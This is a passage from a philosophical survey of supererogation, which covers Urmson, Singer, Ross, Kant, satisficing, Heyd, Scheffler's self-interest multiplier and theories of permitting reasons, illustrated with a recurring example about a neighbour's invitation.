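# Supererogation: how much optional good should count against personal projects and everyday interests

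## Acts beyond duty and the question of how much they count

Supererogation means doing good that duty does not demand. The usual example is risking your life for a stranger. Giving a kidney to a stranger is another, and so, on most accounts, is an unasked favour for a neighbour. The Latin root means paying out more than is due, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the term first appears in the Latin New Testament, in the parable of the Good Samaritan. Secular philosophers took up the subject in earnest only in 1958. Since then they have mostly argued over whether such acts are possible and what could make them optional. They have said less about how much optional good should count against a person's own plans, such as plans for a free evening.

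### Four kinds of act

An act is required (an obligation, or duty) if it would be wrong not to do it, and forbidden if it would be wrong to do it. All other acts are optional, meaning that a person may do them or not.

| Kind of act | Wrong to do? | Wrong not to do? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required | No | Yes | Repaying a debt |
| Forbidden | Yes | No | Stealing |
| Merely permitted | No | No | Drinking tea rather than coffee |
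| Supererogatory | No | No | Falling on a live grenade to shield others |

The bottom two rows have the same pair of answers, but they differ in how the act compares with the other things the person could have done. A supererogatory act is an optional act that is morally better than some permitted alternative. Muñoz defines it in much this way in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, and adds that "better" means only that there is more reason to do it, so the act need not turn out well or earn praise.

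The grenade example comes from the British philosopher J. O. Urmson. A squad is practising with live grenades when one slips from a man's hand and rolls towards the others, and a soldier throws himself on it and dies protecting them. In *Supererogation and the Limits of Reasons*, Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz borrow a much less demanding case from the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. Olivia meets Mary, a recently widowed neighbour who loves baseball but has stopped going to games because she has nobody to go with. Olivia has no particular interest in baseball, but she thinks an invitation would be a nice gesture and "why not?", so they go. It would not have been wrong for Olivia to stay at home or for the soldier to stay where he was.

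When a soldier throws himself on a grenade, his comrades who stay where they are do something merely permitted, but their choice matters more than a choice to drink tea. McNamara, in *Supererogation, Inside and Out*, warns against confusing "optional" with "indifferent". Each man is free to act or stay where he is, even though lives depend on what he does.

Many writers build praise into the definition of supererogation. On what McNamara calls the standard analysis, an act is supererogatory when it is optional, the person deserves praise for doing it, and she would not deserve blame for leaving it undone. McNamara describes a man whose policy is to do the least that morality demands. He has promised Joe 14 pounds of wheat, but he misremembers the figure as 15 and hands over 15. He has done more good than he had to, but he deserves no credit, since he would want the extra pound back if he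 noticed. McNamara concludes that going beyond duty and earning praise are separate things. Going beyond duty is a matter of comparing acts, which is more useful than assessing praise for somebody still deciding what to do. Olivia wants to know whether there is good reason to ring Mary, which is a separate question from what people would think of her afterwards.

### Urmson's complaint, and his second thoughts

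Urmson's article "Saints and Heroes" (1958) attacked the classification in the first three rows of the table. He complained that moral philosophers sorted acts into duties, wrongs and the merely permissible, which left no place for the soldier's act, or for that of a doctor who volunteers to work in a plague-ridden city. Such acts are plainly not wrong. Calling them permissible is true but badly inadequate, because it groups them with drinking tea. Urmson also gave two grounds for denying that they are duties, which Archer lays out as separate arguments in *The Supererogatory and How Not to Accommodate It*.

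One argument starts from the premise that if an act is a duty, others can legitimately demand it. Nobody could legitimately demand that the soldier dive on the grenade, and Urmson thinks it obvious that no superior could "have decently ordered him to do it". So diving on it was not his duty. The other argument starts from the premise that a person who fails in a duty without an excuse is blameworthy. The soldier would not have been blameworthy for holding back, so holding back would have breached no duty.

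Both arguments depend on their opening premise, which ties duty to demands or to blame. It has support from John Stuart Mill, who thought it part of the notion of duty that a person may rightfully be compelled to fulfil it. Pybus disputes the premise in *'Saints and Heroes'*, a 1982 reply that reuses Urmson's title and denies that supererogatory acts exist. Pybus points out that most people never demand honesty of one another, though they believe that honesty is a duty. This seems to miss Urmson's point, which was about whether a demand would be appropriate, not whether anyone makes it. A philosopher who separated duty from both demands and blame would escape both arguments, but Archer replies that this philosopher would also lose the main reasons for wanting a category of the supererogatory.

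The soldier may see things differently. People who do such things often say they only did what they had to. Urmson knew this but did not think it settled whether the act was a duty. If asked whether everyone else in the same position should have done the same, these people would probably say no, which is hard to reconcile with the act being a plain duty.

Thirty years later, Urmson regretted having brought the theological term "supererogation" into moral philosophy, though his 1958 article hardly uses it. He wrote that the result had been to replace an over-simple trichotomy with "a new over-simple tetrachotomy". He still held that saints and heroes do more than their duty, but he objected to using one term for their acts and for ordinary considerateness, decency and chivalry, because he thought these too different to form one category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that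 small kindnesses challenge a theory built on duty as much as falling on a grenade does. That seems right as a point about the table, since Olivia's invitation and the soldier's death both belong in the bottom row. But a version of Urmson's worry remains, because acts that share nothing except being good and optional may differ enormously in how much reason there is to do them.

The theology he had in mind is Roman Catholic. When a man in Matthew's Gospel asks how to gain eternal life, Jesus tells him to keep the commandments, then adds that if he would be perfect he should sell what he has and give to the poor. Drawing on passages like this, the Church distinguished precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels, which commend a more perfect life (poverty, chastity, obedience) to those able to follow it. Those who followed the counsels earned more merit than their own salvation needed. The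 Church held the surplus in a spiritual treasury and drew on it to remit the sins of others. The trade in indulgences grew out of this practice. Luther and Calvin attacked both the trade and the doctrine. They held that no human being, not even a saint, does all that God requires, so nobody has surplus merit, and that salvation comes by grace and not by works.

### How the best act can be optional

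Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz introduce the secular puzzle with a case from Philippa Foot. You own a scarce drug. One acquaintance needs all of it to live, and five other people need only a fifth each. Most people quickly conclude that you have to save the five, because saving five is better than saving one. This inference relies on what Muñoz calls the More Reason Principle: an option is a duty when the reasons for it are stronger than the reasons for each alternative.

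The principle sounds less plausible when applied to other cases. A friend of Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz once gave a kidney to a stranger and probably spared the stranger years of dialysis. Giving the kidney was better than keeping it, so the principle implies that it was obligatory, and that everyone who could do the same but keeps both kidneys is acting wrongly. The same argument applies to any supererogatory act. Such an act has to be better than some permitted alternative, but the principle implies that an option is never permitted when there is more reason to choose another, so if the principle is true, the bottom row of the table is empty.

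Some philosophers accept that result. Those who don't have to say what is wrong with the principle, and one suggestion is that it relies on an ambiguity between two senses of "ought". "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, while "You ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may well be an order. If an act is good, a person ought to do it in the recommending sense. Showing that they ought to do it in the ordering sense takes a further argument about why the act is that person's responsibility.

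Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz make the suggestion more exact. They give every option three scores: how strongly the reasons favour it (F), how far they justify it (J) and how strongly they require it (R). One option is better than another when its F is higher, and an option is obligatory when its R is higher than the J of every alternative. These two rules allow the best option to be optional. The contradiction appears only with an extra assumption, which they call Equal Weight, that an option's F, J and R are always equal. Suppose, with invented figures, that giving the kidney scores 10 on all three and keeping it scores 6. Giving is then both better and obligatory, because 10 exceeds 6. If the J of keeping it rises to 12 and the other scores stay the same, giving is still better because its F is higher, but it is now optional because its R of 10 no longer exceeds the J of keeping the kidney.

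It helps to distinguish three roles a reason can play. A requiring reason tends to make an act obligatory, a commendatory reason recommends an act without demanding it, and a permitting reason tends only to make an act permissible. Philosophers disagree about which of these explains cases like donating a kidney. But once reasons can favour an act strongly without requiring it, the fact that an act is not obligatory no longer settles how strongly the reasons favour it.

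### Three questions that are easy to run together

Much of the confusion about optional good comes from treating the following as one question.

1. Where does duty end?
2. How much weight does the good beyond that point have for someone deciding what to do?
3. Does what a person has already done change the answer to either?

The question of where duty ends is mostly about beneficence, the duty to help others or promote their good. Paying a debt ends the duty to repay it, but there is nearly always someone else to help. Act consequentialism requires you always to do whatever has the best outcome, counting everyone equally, so your duty continues as long as you could be doing more good. Deontological theories leave room for a limit because they hold that duties, rights and permissions do not all derive from producing the best outcome. Most people think the owner of the scarce drug may keep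 it if she needs it to save her own life, even though it would save five others. They do not think she may use it to treat a headache while a million people die. So the limit, if there is one, depends on the stakes, and even firm believers in supererogation have found no easy criterion for where it falls.

Knowing that an act is supererogatory doesn't help us judge how much the good it does should count. Suppose Olivia has kept the evening of the game free to work on a quilt she has been making for a year. Inviting Mary is supererogatory, so Olivia does no wrong if she stays in and sews, but she can't learn anything more from the label. Mary might have friends calling most days and only mildly enjoy the outing. Or she might have barely left the house since the funeral, and the game would be the first thing she has looked forward to in months. Even then, we can suppose she isn't lonely enough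 for Olivia to have a duty to invite her. The invitation is beyond duty in both cases, but there is far more reason to make it in the second. Olivia needs to know whether that reason is strong enough to outweigh an evening on the quilt.

People confuse these two questions in both directions. Some conclude that because an act is optional, they can ignore the good it would do. Others conclude that because an act would do a lot of good, it must be a duty. A writer in the New Statesman (2022) asks when beneficence outweighs our reasons for keeping what we have, and compares the price of a better television with a donation to a charity that could save someone's sight. Hardly anyone will doubt that the sight matters more, but "outweighs" might mean either that there is more reason to give the money away or that keeping it would be wrong. Inferring the second claim from the first requires something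 like the principle that caused trouble in the kidney case.

Past good deeds might also affect how much a further one counts. Say that Olivia has already taken Mary to nine games this season. Those games might bear on whether duty could ever call for a tenth, or on how much a tenth should count against the quilt, and they could matter to one of these without mattering to the other. They could matter even if we reject the old doctrine of merit, as most modern theorists of supererogation do, which treated good works as credit that could be stored up and spent, even on other people's sins. Mary would enjoy the tenth game as much as the first, which is a reason to think that nothing has changed, but Olivia has now given up nine evenings.

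## What the main moral theories say about good that is not required

Suppose Olivia has repaid her debts and kept her promises, nobody depends on her, and she has a free Saturday and $200 she doesn't need. She could sew, take Mary to a tenth game, spend the day at a food bank or send the money to famine relief. Philosophers have written at length about debts and promises, but it is less clear what their theories imply about how Olivia uses her Saturday and the $200.

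### Doing the most good

Act consequentialism always requires the act with the best outcome, so Olivia has a free choice only when two options tie for best. Suppose, with invented figures, that a day on the quilt is worth 5 units of well-being, all of which goes to Olivia. The game is worth 6, of which Mary gets 4, and the food bank is worth 9. Sewing is then wrong, and so is inviting Mary, even though it does more good than sewing. Volunteering at the food bank may be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives an example in which volunteering at one is wrong if you could do more good by delivering medical aid in Africa. Olivia must also keep giving money away as long as the next gift would benefit others more than keeping the money would benefit her.

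Some consequentialists argue that their view requires less in practice than it seems to. Henry Sidgwick pointed out that people know far more about the needs of those around them than about the needs of distant strangers, so they often do the most good close to home. Others argue that people do more good over a lifetime by following simple rules they can keep than by working out the best act each time. Either argument might support Olivia's going to the ball game. But a well-off person can hardly doubt that $1,000 does more for people it saves from starvation than for her own family. Both arguments are also about how to decide when you don't know enough, so if another act would in fact have done more good, her choice is still wrong under consequentialism.

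It is tempting to think that rejecting consequentialism gets rid of these demands. Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the full text of which is in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, is the best-known reason to doubt this. Singer was writing in November 1971, when at least nine million refugees from East Bengal were destitute. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and all donors together had given about £65 million. He assumed that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad, and added a principle that comes in two strengths:

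- **Strong:** if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
- **Weak:** if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

Singer illustrates the principle with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Wading in would muddy your clothes, which is insignificant, and the child's death would be very bad, so on either version you ought to wade in. Neither version makes an exception for distance or for cases where somebody else could help. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, and that you would have to save the child even if other people round the pond were doing nothing. If so, the same reasoning applies to money that people spend on clothes to look well dressed rather than to keep warm. Singer says they ought to give it to famine relief, and that doing so is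 not supererogatory because keeping the money is wrong.

The strong version of Singer's principle requires you to give until a further gift would cause you or your dependents as much suffering as it would relieve, which would leave you nearly as poor as a Bengali refugee. Singer thinks this version is correct. The weak version probably requires less, since becoming that poor is itself a significant loss. He included the weak version to show that even a principle he thought nobody could deny would change how affluent people live.

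Neither version of Singer's principle depends on consequentialism. Singer counts doing something "wrong in itself" as a sacrifice of comparable importance, so people who think it wrong to kill or lie for the greater good can accept his principle. The principle also applies only to preventing bad things. Singer allows that making people as happy as possible might be good but optional, which could matter to Olivia if Mary is perfectly content and would just enjoy the game. A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Singer, "Famine, Affluence, and Morality"*, describes his principles as weaker and less controversial than act utilitarianism, the version of act consequentialism that counts only welfare. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who leans towards deontology, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that arguments like Singer's persuaded him to pledge a tenth of his income. Speaking from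 impression rather than a survey, he expects that virtually all non-consequentialists would call such a pledge praiseworthy, and wouldn't be surprised if most thought giving that much obligatory for a middle-class person in a rich country.

Singer's pond case doesn't support the strong principle. Everybody agrees that you must muddy your clothes to save the child, but to support the strong principle we would need a case in which everybody agrees that you must give up something like both your legs. The pond may not establish a duty to give to famine relief either. Suppose you pass it on your way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives. If saving the child were just one way of doing good, you should walk on, because two lives are more than one. Many people think you have to stop. If they are right, the case shows that we have a duty of rescue that is stricter than the general duty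 to help, and it has less bearing on charity than Singer thought.

The study guide *Peter Singer's ‘Famine, Affluence, and Morality’* challenges defenders of this reply to explain why deaths in emergencies should matter more than equally preventable deaths from ongoing causes. One explanation is that people informally insure one another against rare disasters by agreeing to help when one happens. The guide objects that this excludes infants and anyone else who could not return the favour, and that mutual insurance is the wrong reason to pull a child out of a pond. Both objections seem right, but they defeat only this explanation of the duty of rescue, and there may be a better one.

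To apply the weak principle to charity, we have to decide what is morally significant. The guide treats designer clothes as trivial and a good life for one's own child as significant, and says that cases in between are unclear. It adds that many hobbies become less rewarding with each extra hour, so a person might halve the time and keep most of the enjoyment. The philosopher John Arthur objected that someone could consider fashionable dress morally significant without being obviously irrational. In a postscript that Giving What We Can also reprints, Singer agreed, and concluded that the weak principle makes the duty too easy to avoid. So Olivia can't use the weak principle to decide whether she may spend Saturday on the quilt, because she would first have to know how much the quilt matters.

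### Ross and the limits of beneficence

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) rejects the idea that producing good is the only thing that makes acts right. He says a promise creates a prima facie duty, something that is your duty unless a weightier consideration stands against it. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. Ross thinks you should keep the promise, and that only a much bigger difference would justify breaking it. Wrongs you have done and favours you have received also create special duties.

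Ross also lists beneficence as a duty, and he sets no upper limit to it. When we are under no special obligation, he writes, "we ought to do what will produce most good". Olivia has kept her promises and paid her debts, so on Saturday Ross's view requires her to maximise the good, just as consequentialism does. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, conclude that Ross's view leaves no conceptual space for supererogation.

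Ross has a broader idea of the good than many consequentialists, one that includes virtue, knowledge, pleasure and the distribution of happiness according to merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* explains that he treats self-improvement as part of the duty to produce as much good as possible, so Olivia could count what she learns from making the quilt. She could also count her pleasure in it, since Ross thinks we have a duty to produce our own pleasure, as long as we think of it as something an impartial spectator would approve. But she can't give that pleasure extra weight because it is hers. A promise to Mary would count for more than the good that keeping it would do, whereas a year's work on the quilt would count only for the good it does.

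G. E. Moore held that we must always produce the most good. Ross notes that some people will reject Moore's theory simply because it makes the distinction between oneself and others morally insignificant. This criticism seems to apply to Ross's own theory, which also makes the distinction insignificant when no special duties apply. Later philosophers have tried to restore the distinction with a prerogative, a permission to give your own interests more weight than an impartial view would.

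Ross is also much less exact about how to compare goods than about the duty to maximise them. He sees no general rules for ranking prima facie duties, and quotes Aristotle's remark that the decision rests with perception. Many other deontologists avoid his demanding conclusion by limiting the duty to help. McNaughton and Rawling write that at some point people have done all that duty demands and may decline to do more, but that this point is "hard to determine". Olivia would therefore not know whether she had reached it.

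### How much latitude Kant allows

Immanuel Kant distinguished perfect duties, such as repaying a debt, from imperfect ones. An imperfect duty requires us to adopt an end, such as other people's happiness, but leaves some choice about when and how much to act on it. Kant wrote that a perfect duty allows no exception for inclination, and Thomas Hill infers that imperfect duties do allow such exceptions (Wilson 2017). On Hill's reading, Olivia must care about other people's happiness and regularly act on that concern, but on a particular Saturday she may stay in because she would rather sew. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* (Galvin 2025) defends this "latitudinal" interpretation against a "rigorist" one, on which a nonmoral interest like sewing never entitles anyone to pass up a chance to help.

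Hill thinks that Kant's theory has room for supererogation. Fritts and Miller (2023) quote his conditions in *Must We Be Perfect?*. The act must be of a kind that an imperfect duty commends, and the person must do it from a sense of duty or respect for moral reasons. No stricter duty may require or forbid it, and there must be an acceptable alternative that no imperfect duty calls for. Finally, the person must already have acted on the principle "often and continually". This last condition is the closest Hill comes to a quantity, but it sets no rate or amount. Olivia might meet it after nine games and would not after one, but it doesn't settle whether nine games with one neighbour are enough for somebody who has never given to charity.

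In *Kantian Ethics and Supererogation*, Marcia Baron (1987) argues that Kant cannot recognise supererogatory acts and that this is not a flaw in his theory. She objects that Hill brings these acts back under duty by requiring a sense of duty as the motive. On her view, a person can't be more charitable than the duty of charity requires, however often she gives. The tenth game fulfils the same duty as the first. It doesn't follow that Olivia must go, because a duty without an upper limit need not require help on every occasion, and only the rigorist reading requires that. In *A Kantian Take on the Supererogatory*, Baron (2016) sets aside the interpretation of Kant and argues that ethics in general can do without the category, though she considers whether institutions might need it.

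Fritts and Miller raise a different problem for Hill. They argue that parents have an imperfect duty to feed their children, since children need feeding sometimes but not constantly. Giving a child an extra apple may be good and optional, but nobody would call it going beyond duty, and too much food could do as much harm as too little. This is a fair objection to defining supererogation by latitude alone. It has less force against Hill's view of charity, since giving more meals to someone who is starving keeps doing good.

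The more serious difficulty is that if latitude lets you help as much or as little as you choose, you could refuse even when helping would require no sacrifice. Some Kantians reply that a person who does this hasn't really adopted other people's happiness as an end. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands points out, the sacrifice involved must be what excuses people on other occasions, and latitude does not explain how much sacrifice is enough. In *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties* (2023), Douglas Portmore turns from acts to attitudes. He argues that we fulfil an imperfect duty by forming certain attitudes, and go beyond it by forming morally better ones than it requires. On this view, Olivia might go beyond her duty by caring about Mary more than she has to, but she would still have to decide what to do on Saturday.

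### Doing enough good

Other philosophers directly weaken the duty to promote the good. On a satisficing view, which Michael Slote developed in the 1980s, an act is right if it does enough good, even if another would do more. An outcome may be good enough in absolute terms because everyone in it, or a reasonable proportion of them, has a reasonably good life. Or it may be good enough because you have made a reasonable share of the improvement you could have made. Thomas Hurka discussed this second sense in 1990, and it marks off optional good more clearly than most other theories do. If the share is two thirds, and the most good Olivia could do with her Saturday and her $200 is 90 units, she has to do 60, and anything more is supererogatory.

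Satisficing theories don't account for how much a person must sacrifice to do good. Suppose a theory requires people to do at least two-thirds of the good they could do. If one button would do 60 units of good and another would do 90, and both are equally easy to press, the theory permits pressing the first. Most people would think this wrong, since nothing counts in favour of holding back. Somebody who could save six lives by giving up their own would have to save only four, but this is no relief if saving four would also kill them. Lowering the requirement to a quarter might still leave somebody having to give up everything, and it would permit the person at the buttons to do even less good.

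Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism takes the agent's sacrifice into account indirectly. It holds that an act is right if the best set of moral rules requires or permits it. The best set is the one that would have the best consequences over time if a large majority of people, say 90%, internalised it. Very demanding rules do badly on this test because people disobey them and teaching them takes enormous effort. The theory can therefore permit you not to sacrifice your life to save two strangers. Like the view that you need only do your fair share, it can also reduce what you have to give to charity, because it assumes that most other people accept the rules too.

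Nobody knows exactly what the best rules would require. A demanding rule that people obey 30% of the time might do more good than an easier one that they obey 80% of the time. The best rules may also depend on whether we assume that 70% or 90% of people accept them, and rules designed for widespread acceptance may work badly where few people accept them. Singer anticipated part of this problem when discussing the idea that a moral code should not ask too much of ordinary people. He argued that what people think they can manage depends on what those around them do, so giving away half one's income seems absurd in a society that regards 5% from a wealthy man as very generous. He added that the best code to demand of others may differ from what we ourselves ought to do, which is a difficulty for Hooker because he uses the code to settle both.

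Fritts and Miller doubt that rule utilitarianism leaves room for supererogation. They imagine a rule of giving 20% of one's income, chosen because most people who gave more would grow weary and stop. If the rule is only a guide to doing the most good, they argue, a donor who knows she won't grow weary must give more. If the rule is strict, she must give 20% and does wrong by giving more. The second half of this argument works only if the rule is to give exactly 20%. A rule of giving at least 20% would permit larger gifts, and it is hard to see why a society would do better with a rule that forbids them.

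### Heyd's defence of optional good

The theories so far concern where duty stops. David Heyd, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supererogation, thinks there is something valuable about acting beyond duty. He imagines a world in which every good act is a duty and everybody does their duty easily, without giving up any of their own aims. He thinks this world would lack something of moral value, because people in it would have no chance to give what nobody could require of them. Somebody who acts beyond duty does so on her own initiative and can show personal concern for a particular person. Such acts may also build trust and community, and some social scientists have defended voluntary blood donation on similar grounds.

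His account fits Olivia's invitation well, since Mary might value the invitation partly because Olivia didn't have to ask. But it can't help Olivia decide where her duty ends, and Heyd accepts that anyone who bases supererogation on freedom and personal concern has "no easy criteria" for the boundary. Some philosophers appeal to experience, because feeling that something is required differs from feeling free to do it or not, but they accept that this is at most evidence that supererogation is possible. Heyd's account also doesn't explain why there is so much more reason to give a stranger a kidney than to take Mary to a game, since both are fully optional.

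Fritts and Miller also question whether supererogatory acts get their value from being morally optional. They suggest that we may admire these acts because people do them selflessly and without fear of punishment, which can also be true of obligatory acts. The philosopher Rebecca Stangl put a case to them in which a traveller carelessly misses a flight and arrives at 2am instead of 8pm, and her sister still comes to collect her. Stangl thinks the sister does better than if she had come at 8pm as agreed. Fritts and Miller reply that the later trip is better because it is a greater burden on the sister, and that we can say this without calling it supererogatory. Their reply explains why we admire the sister, but not whether it would have been wrong for her to tell the traveller to take a taxi.

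### The case for abolishing the category

Susan Hale argued in 1991 that every morally good act is a duty. She held that acts that seem supererogatory fall under imperfect duties, and that only another duty can excuse us from doing them. On her view, we have no duty to ourselves to take a pleasant holiday, so we must give the money for it to people who are suffering. Olivia's quilt would not excuse her either, unless she owed it to somebody.

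Fritts and Miller reach a similar conclusion without relying on Kant or any other particular theory. They defend perfectionism, the view that we are always obliged to do the best available act, or one of the best if several tie. They argue that none of the main moral theories produces a category of supererogatory acts, and that people who believe in such acts rely mostly on intuitions, such as the feeling that decent people can't be failing in their duties all the time. Psychologists have found that people overestimate their own abilities and goodness, and it is easy to think yourself decent when your neighbours behave much as you do. Fritts and Miller also think perfectionism is simpler because it puts obligation at the top of the moral scale, whereas believers in supererogation put it lower and struggle to explain why it falls at that point.

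The standard reply relies on the distinction between an "ought" that recommends and one that commands. Fritts and Miller object that this adds a needless second meaning, and they use a single "ought" that grows stronger as the moral reasons do. But people already use the word in both ways, to recommend an exhibition or to tell someone to attend a meeting. A theory that drops one of these uses implies that the soldier's comrades fail in an obligation when they stay where they are. The distinction also doesn't need an exact boundary, just as some people are tall and others are not even though there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall.

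Fritts and Miller try to make their conclusion easier to accept by separating obligation from blame. The comrades might have failed in an obligation without deserving blame, because it was so demanding. They also argue that you can have an obligation nobody may force you to meet, as a father does to bring up his children. This avoids Urmson's arguments, which tied duty to demands and blame, but it makes perfectionism a less striking view. If Olivia can fail in an obligation without deserving blame, and nobody may make her meet it, then calling the invitation obligatory is close to saying that it is the best thing she could do, and someone who believes in supererogation could agree with that.

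Perfectionism would not determine how Olivia should spend her Saturday either. It would require her to do whatever is best, but she would need another theory to find out whether that is the game, the food bank or the quilt. Fritts and Miller see no reason to think that working for an hour and giving the £10 to a malaria charity is always better than spending the hour tutoring a struggling pupil, and they allow that the best life may include many ordinary activities.

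Act consequentialism, Ross's account of beneficence and Singer's strong principle are the most definite of these theories about how far duty extends, and the dispute is over whether they require too much. Satisficing is definite once somebody has chosen the fraction, but it is open to the objection about what the agent must give up. Perfectionism is definite only when combined with a theory of what is best. Singer's weak principle, Hill's reading of Kant, Hooker's rules and the deontologists' limits on beneficence are vague about where duty ends. Most of the theories that leave room for good beyond duty don't specify how much it should count once Olivia has done what duty requires. Heyd gives a reason to value acting beyond duty, but no way to weigh one optional act against another or against a day's sewing.

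## Weighing a cost to yourself against a duty to help

Satisficing theories let people do less than the most good they could, regardless of how much they would have to sacrifice to do more. A more direct approach is to keep a strong duty to promote the good and weigh the agent's own sacrifice against it. The best-known version is in Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994, first published in 1982). Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests a certain amount more weight than anyone else's. They may therefore do something else if the act with the best outcome would require a large enough sacrifice.

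### The multiplier

Scheffler's original statement of this prerogative was hard to follow. Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, complained that it literally compares the difference between two quantities with a proportion. He restated it with a multiplier, M, which Scheffler used in a later essay. M is the number of units of good to others that one unit of cost to yourself may offset. If B is the benefit to others of your helping and C is the net cost to you, you may decline to help when:

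B ≤ M × C

When B is greater than M × C, you have to help. If several acts would have better outcomes than the one you prefer, your preferred act has to pass this test against each of them.

Suppose that M is 10, so that you must help only if the benefit to others is more than 10 times the cost to you. If helping would cost you 1 unit, you may decline when it would give others 8 or 10 units, but you must help when it would give them 12. If M is 2, you must help in all three cases, and if M is 100, you may decline in all three. Setting M at 1 brings back act consequentialism, and putting no limit on M gives egoism, on which you may always do whatever is best for yourself.

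So the answer depends almost entirely on M, and nobody has derived a value for it. The figure of 10 is only an illustration. Scheffler says that any satisfactory version of his view would have to settle how much extra weight people may give themselves, but he doesn't settle it. He calls the suggestion of mathematical precision "wholly artificial". He defends the formula as a rough model of how ordinary morality already treats costs, since most people think a large enough cost excuses you from helping and a small one doesn't.

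Olivia's case shows how much is left open. A Saturday spent on the quilt was worth 5 units to her, and a day at the food bank would do 9 units of good. If all 9 go to other people, she may sew as long as M is at least 1.8, which is a modest value. Her $200 is a harder case. If losing it would make her 1 unit worse off and it would do 50 units of good as famine relief, she has to give it away if M is 10 but may keep it if M is 100. Both values might look reasonable to someone who hadn't worked out their implications.

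Scheffler rejects a rule that would require you to produce the best outcomes for half of your time and let you do anything with the other half. He objects that it would divide each person into "a perfect egoist and a perfect consequentialist". A con artist or a torturer could do as he liked in the free half, and nobody could take any special interest in their own plans in the other half. The multiplier avoids both problems because it applies all the time. Olivia may sew on any day when little is at stake for others, but she must stop whenever enough is at stake.

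M might also vary with who needs the help. Suppose you may prefer one unit of your own good to up to ten for a stranger, and your duty to promote your child's good is five times as strong as your duty to promote a stranger's. Then you may prefer one unit of your own good to at most two for your child (ten divided by five). Scheffler suggests that someone who makes a promise ordinarily gives up the right to favour her own interests over those of the person she made it to. If Olivia had promised to take Mary to the game, she could still break her promise in order to do more good elsewhere, but not because she would rather sew.

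### Why a cost can permit without requiring

The formula specifies when a cost to you defeats the duty to help, but not what kind of consideration the cost is. The cost might be a requiring reason, like the reason to help, but one that counts against helping. This view is simpler because it uses only one kind of reason, but it gives people far less choice than it seems to.

Suppose each unit of good to others gives you a requiring reason with a weight of exactly 1, and each unit of cost to you gives you a requiring reason with a weight of exactly 10. Helping would cost you 1 unit, so the reason against helping has a weight of 10. If the benefit to others is 8, the reason against is stronger, and because it is a requiring reason, you must not help. If the benefit is 12, you must help. You have a choice only when the benefit is exactly 10, and the slightest change in the benefit removes that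 choice.

Suppose that the cost gives you only a permitting reason, again with a weight of 10. A benefit of 8 is too small to overcome it, so you may decline. You may also help, because a permitting reason doesn't tend to make anything obligatory. You may do either when the benefit is 10 as well. When the benefit reaches 12, the reason to help overcomes the permitting reason, and you have to help.

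| Benefit to others, at a cost of 1 to you | If the cost is a requiring reason | If the cost is a permitting reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | You must not help | You may help or decline |
| 10 | You may help or decline | You may help or decline |
| 12 | You must help | You must help |

The results in the last column are much closer to what most people believe, which is that a person who gives up something important for others does nothing wrong, even if she could have refused. Scheffler built this into his view. His prerogative always permits people to bring about the best outcome, and he calls it supererogatory to sacrifice your own projects for the greater good when you didn't have to.

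Kagan found that two other philosophers each explained only half of this. Thomas Nagel held that wanting to become a first-rate pianist gives you reasons to practise that other people don't share, and that these can outweigh the good you could do instead. But if the reason to practise is stronger, it is hard to see why you would be free to skip practice and help somebody. David Heyd claimed that reasons to pursue your own ends and reasons to promote human welfare can't be compared in strength. That would leave you free to act on either, but it would also mean that even the greatest need couldn't outweigh a trivial cost to you, and Heyd believed in some duties to help.

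Permitting reasons avoid both problems. In a 2004 book on rationality, Joshua Gert distinguished reasons that require an act from reasons that only justify it, and in 2012 Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert defended permissions that have weights, as duties do. A permission to protect two units of your own good is stronger than a permission to protect one, in that it can outweigh some duties that the other can't. The idea takes getting used to, and it needs two kinds of reason where the simpler view needs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count this as a decisive flaw, because "ought" and "permitted" are equally basic and we can define either in terms of the other.

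Muñoz calls these permitting reasons prerogatives. A prerogative to keep your kidney helps justify keeping it but doesn't make keeping it better, so donating can still be the best act without being a duty.

The multiplier determines when you may refuse to help, but not which choice is best. If M is 10 and Olivia would lose 1 unit by helping Mary, she may refuse whether Mary would gain 2 units or 9, although there is far more reason to help when Mary would gain 9.

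Theron Pummer gives a slightly different account of permitting reasons in his 2023 book *The Rules of Rescue*. Muñoz's review of the book illustrates the account with three cases. In the first, you can save a stranger's life without sacrificing anything, and you have to do it. In the second, saving the stranger would mean losing your legs, and you may refuse. In the third, you could save the stranger only by crushing the legs of somebody who hasn't agreed to it, and that would be wrong. The harm in the third case counts against the rescue. Pummer thinks losing your own legs does not count against it in that way, and only stops the stranger's need from making the rescue a duty.

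Muñoz thinks this is essentially right, but he asks why a harm to yourself should work so differently from a harm to anybody else. It is also odd that a harm to yourself should mean the stranger's need no longer makes a rescue required, but still makes it recommended. Pummer offers no deeper theory to explain this. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Rules of Rescue*, he supports his rules by appealing to intuitions about simplified, "clean" rescue cases like these. Such cases support the view that harm to yourself can make it permissible to refuse, but they can't explain why.

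### Parfit's imprecise weights

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that requiring reasons could leave people a real choice without permitting reasons. The view in the middle column of the table is wrong only because it gives the two reasons exact weights. Parfit held that reasons to promote your own good and reasons to promote everyone's good can be compared only imprecisely. Sometimes one is clearly stronger, but in many cases neither is stronger and they are not exactly equal, so you may act on either.

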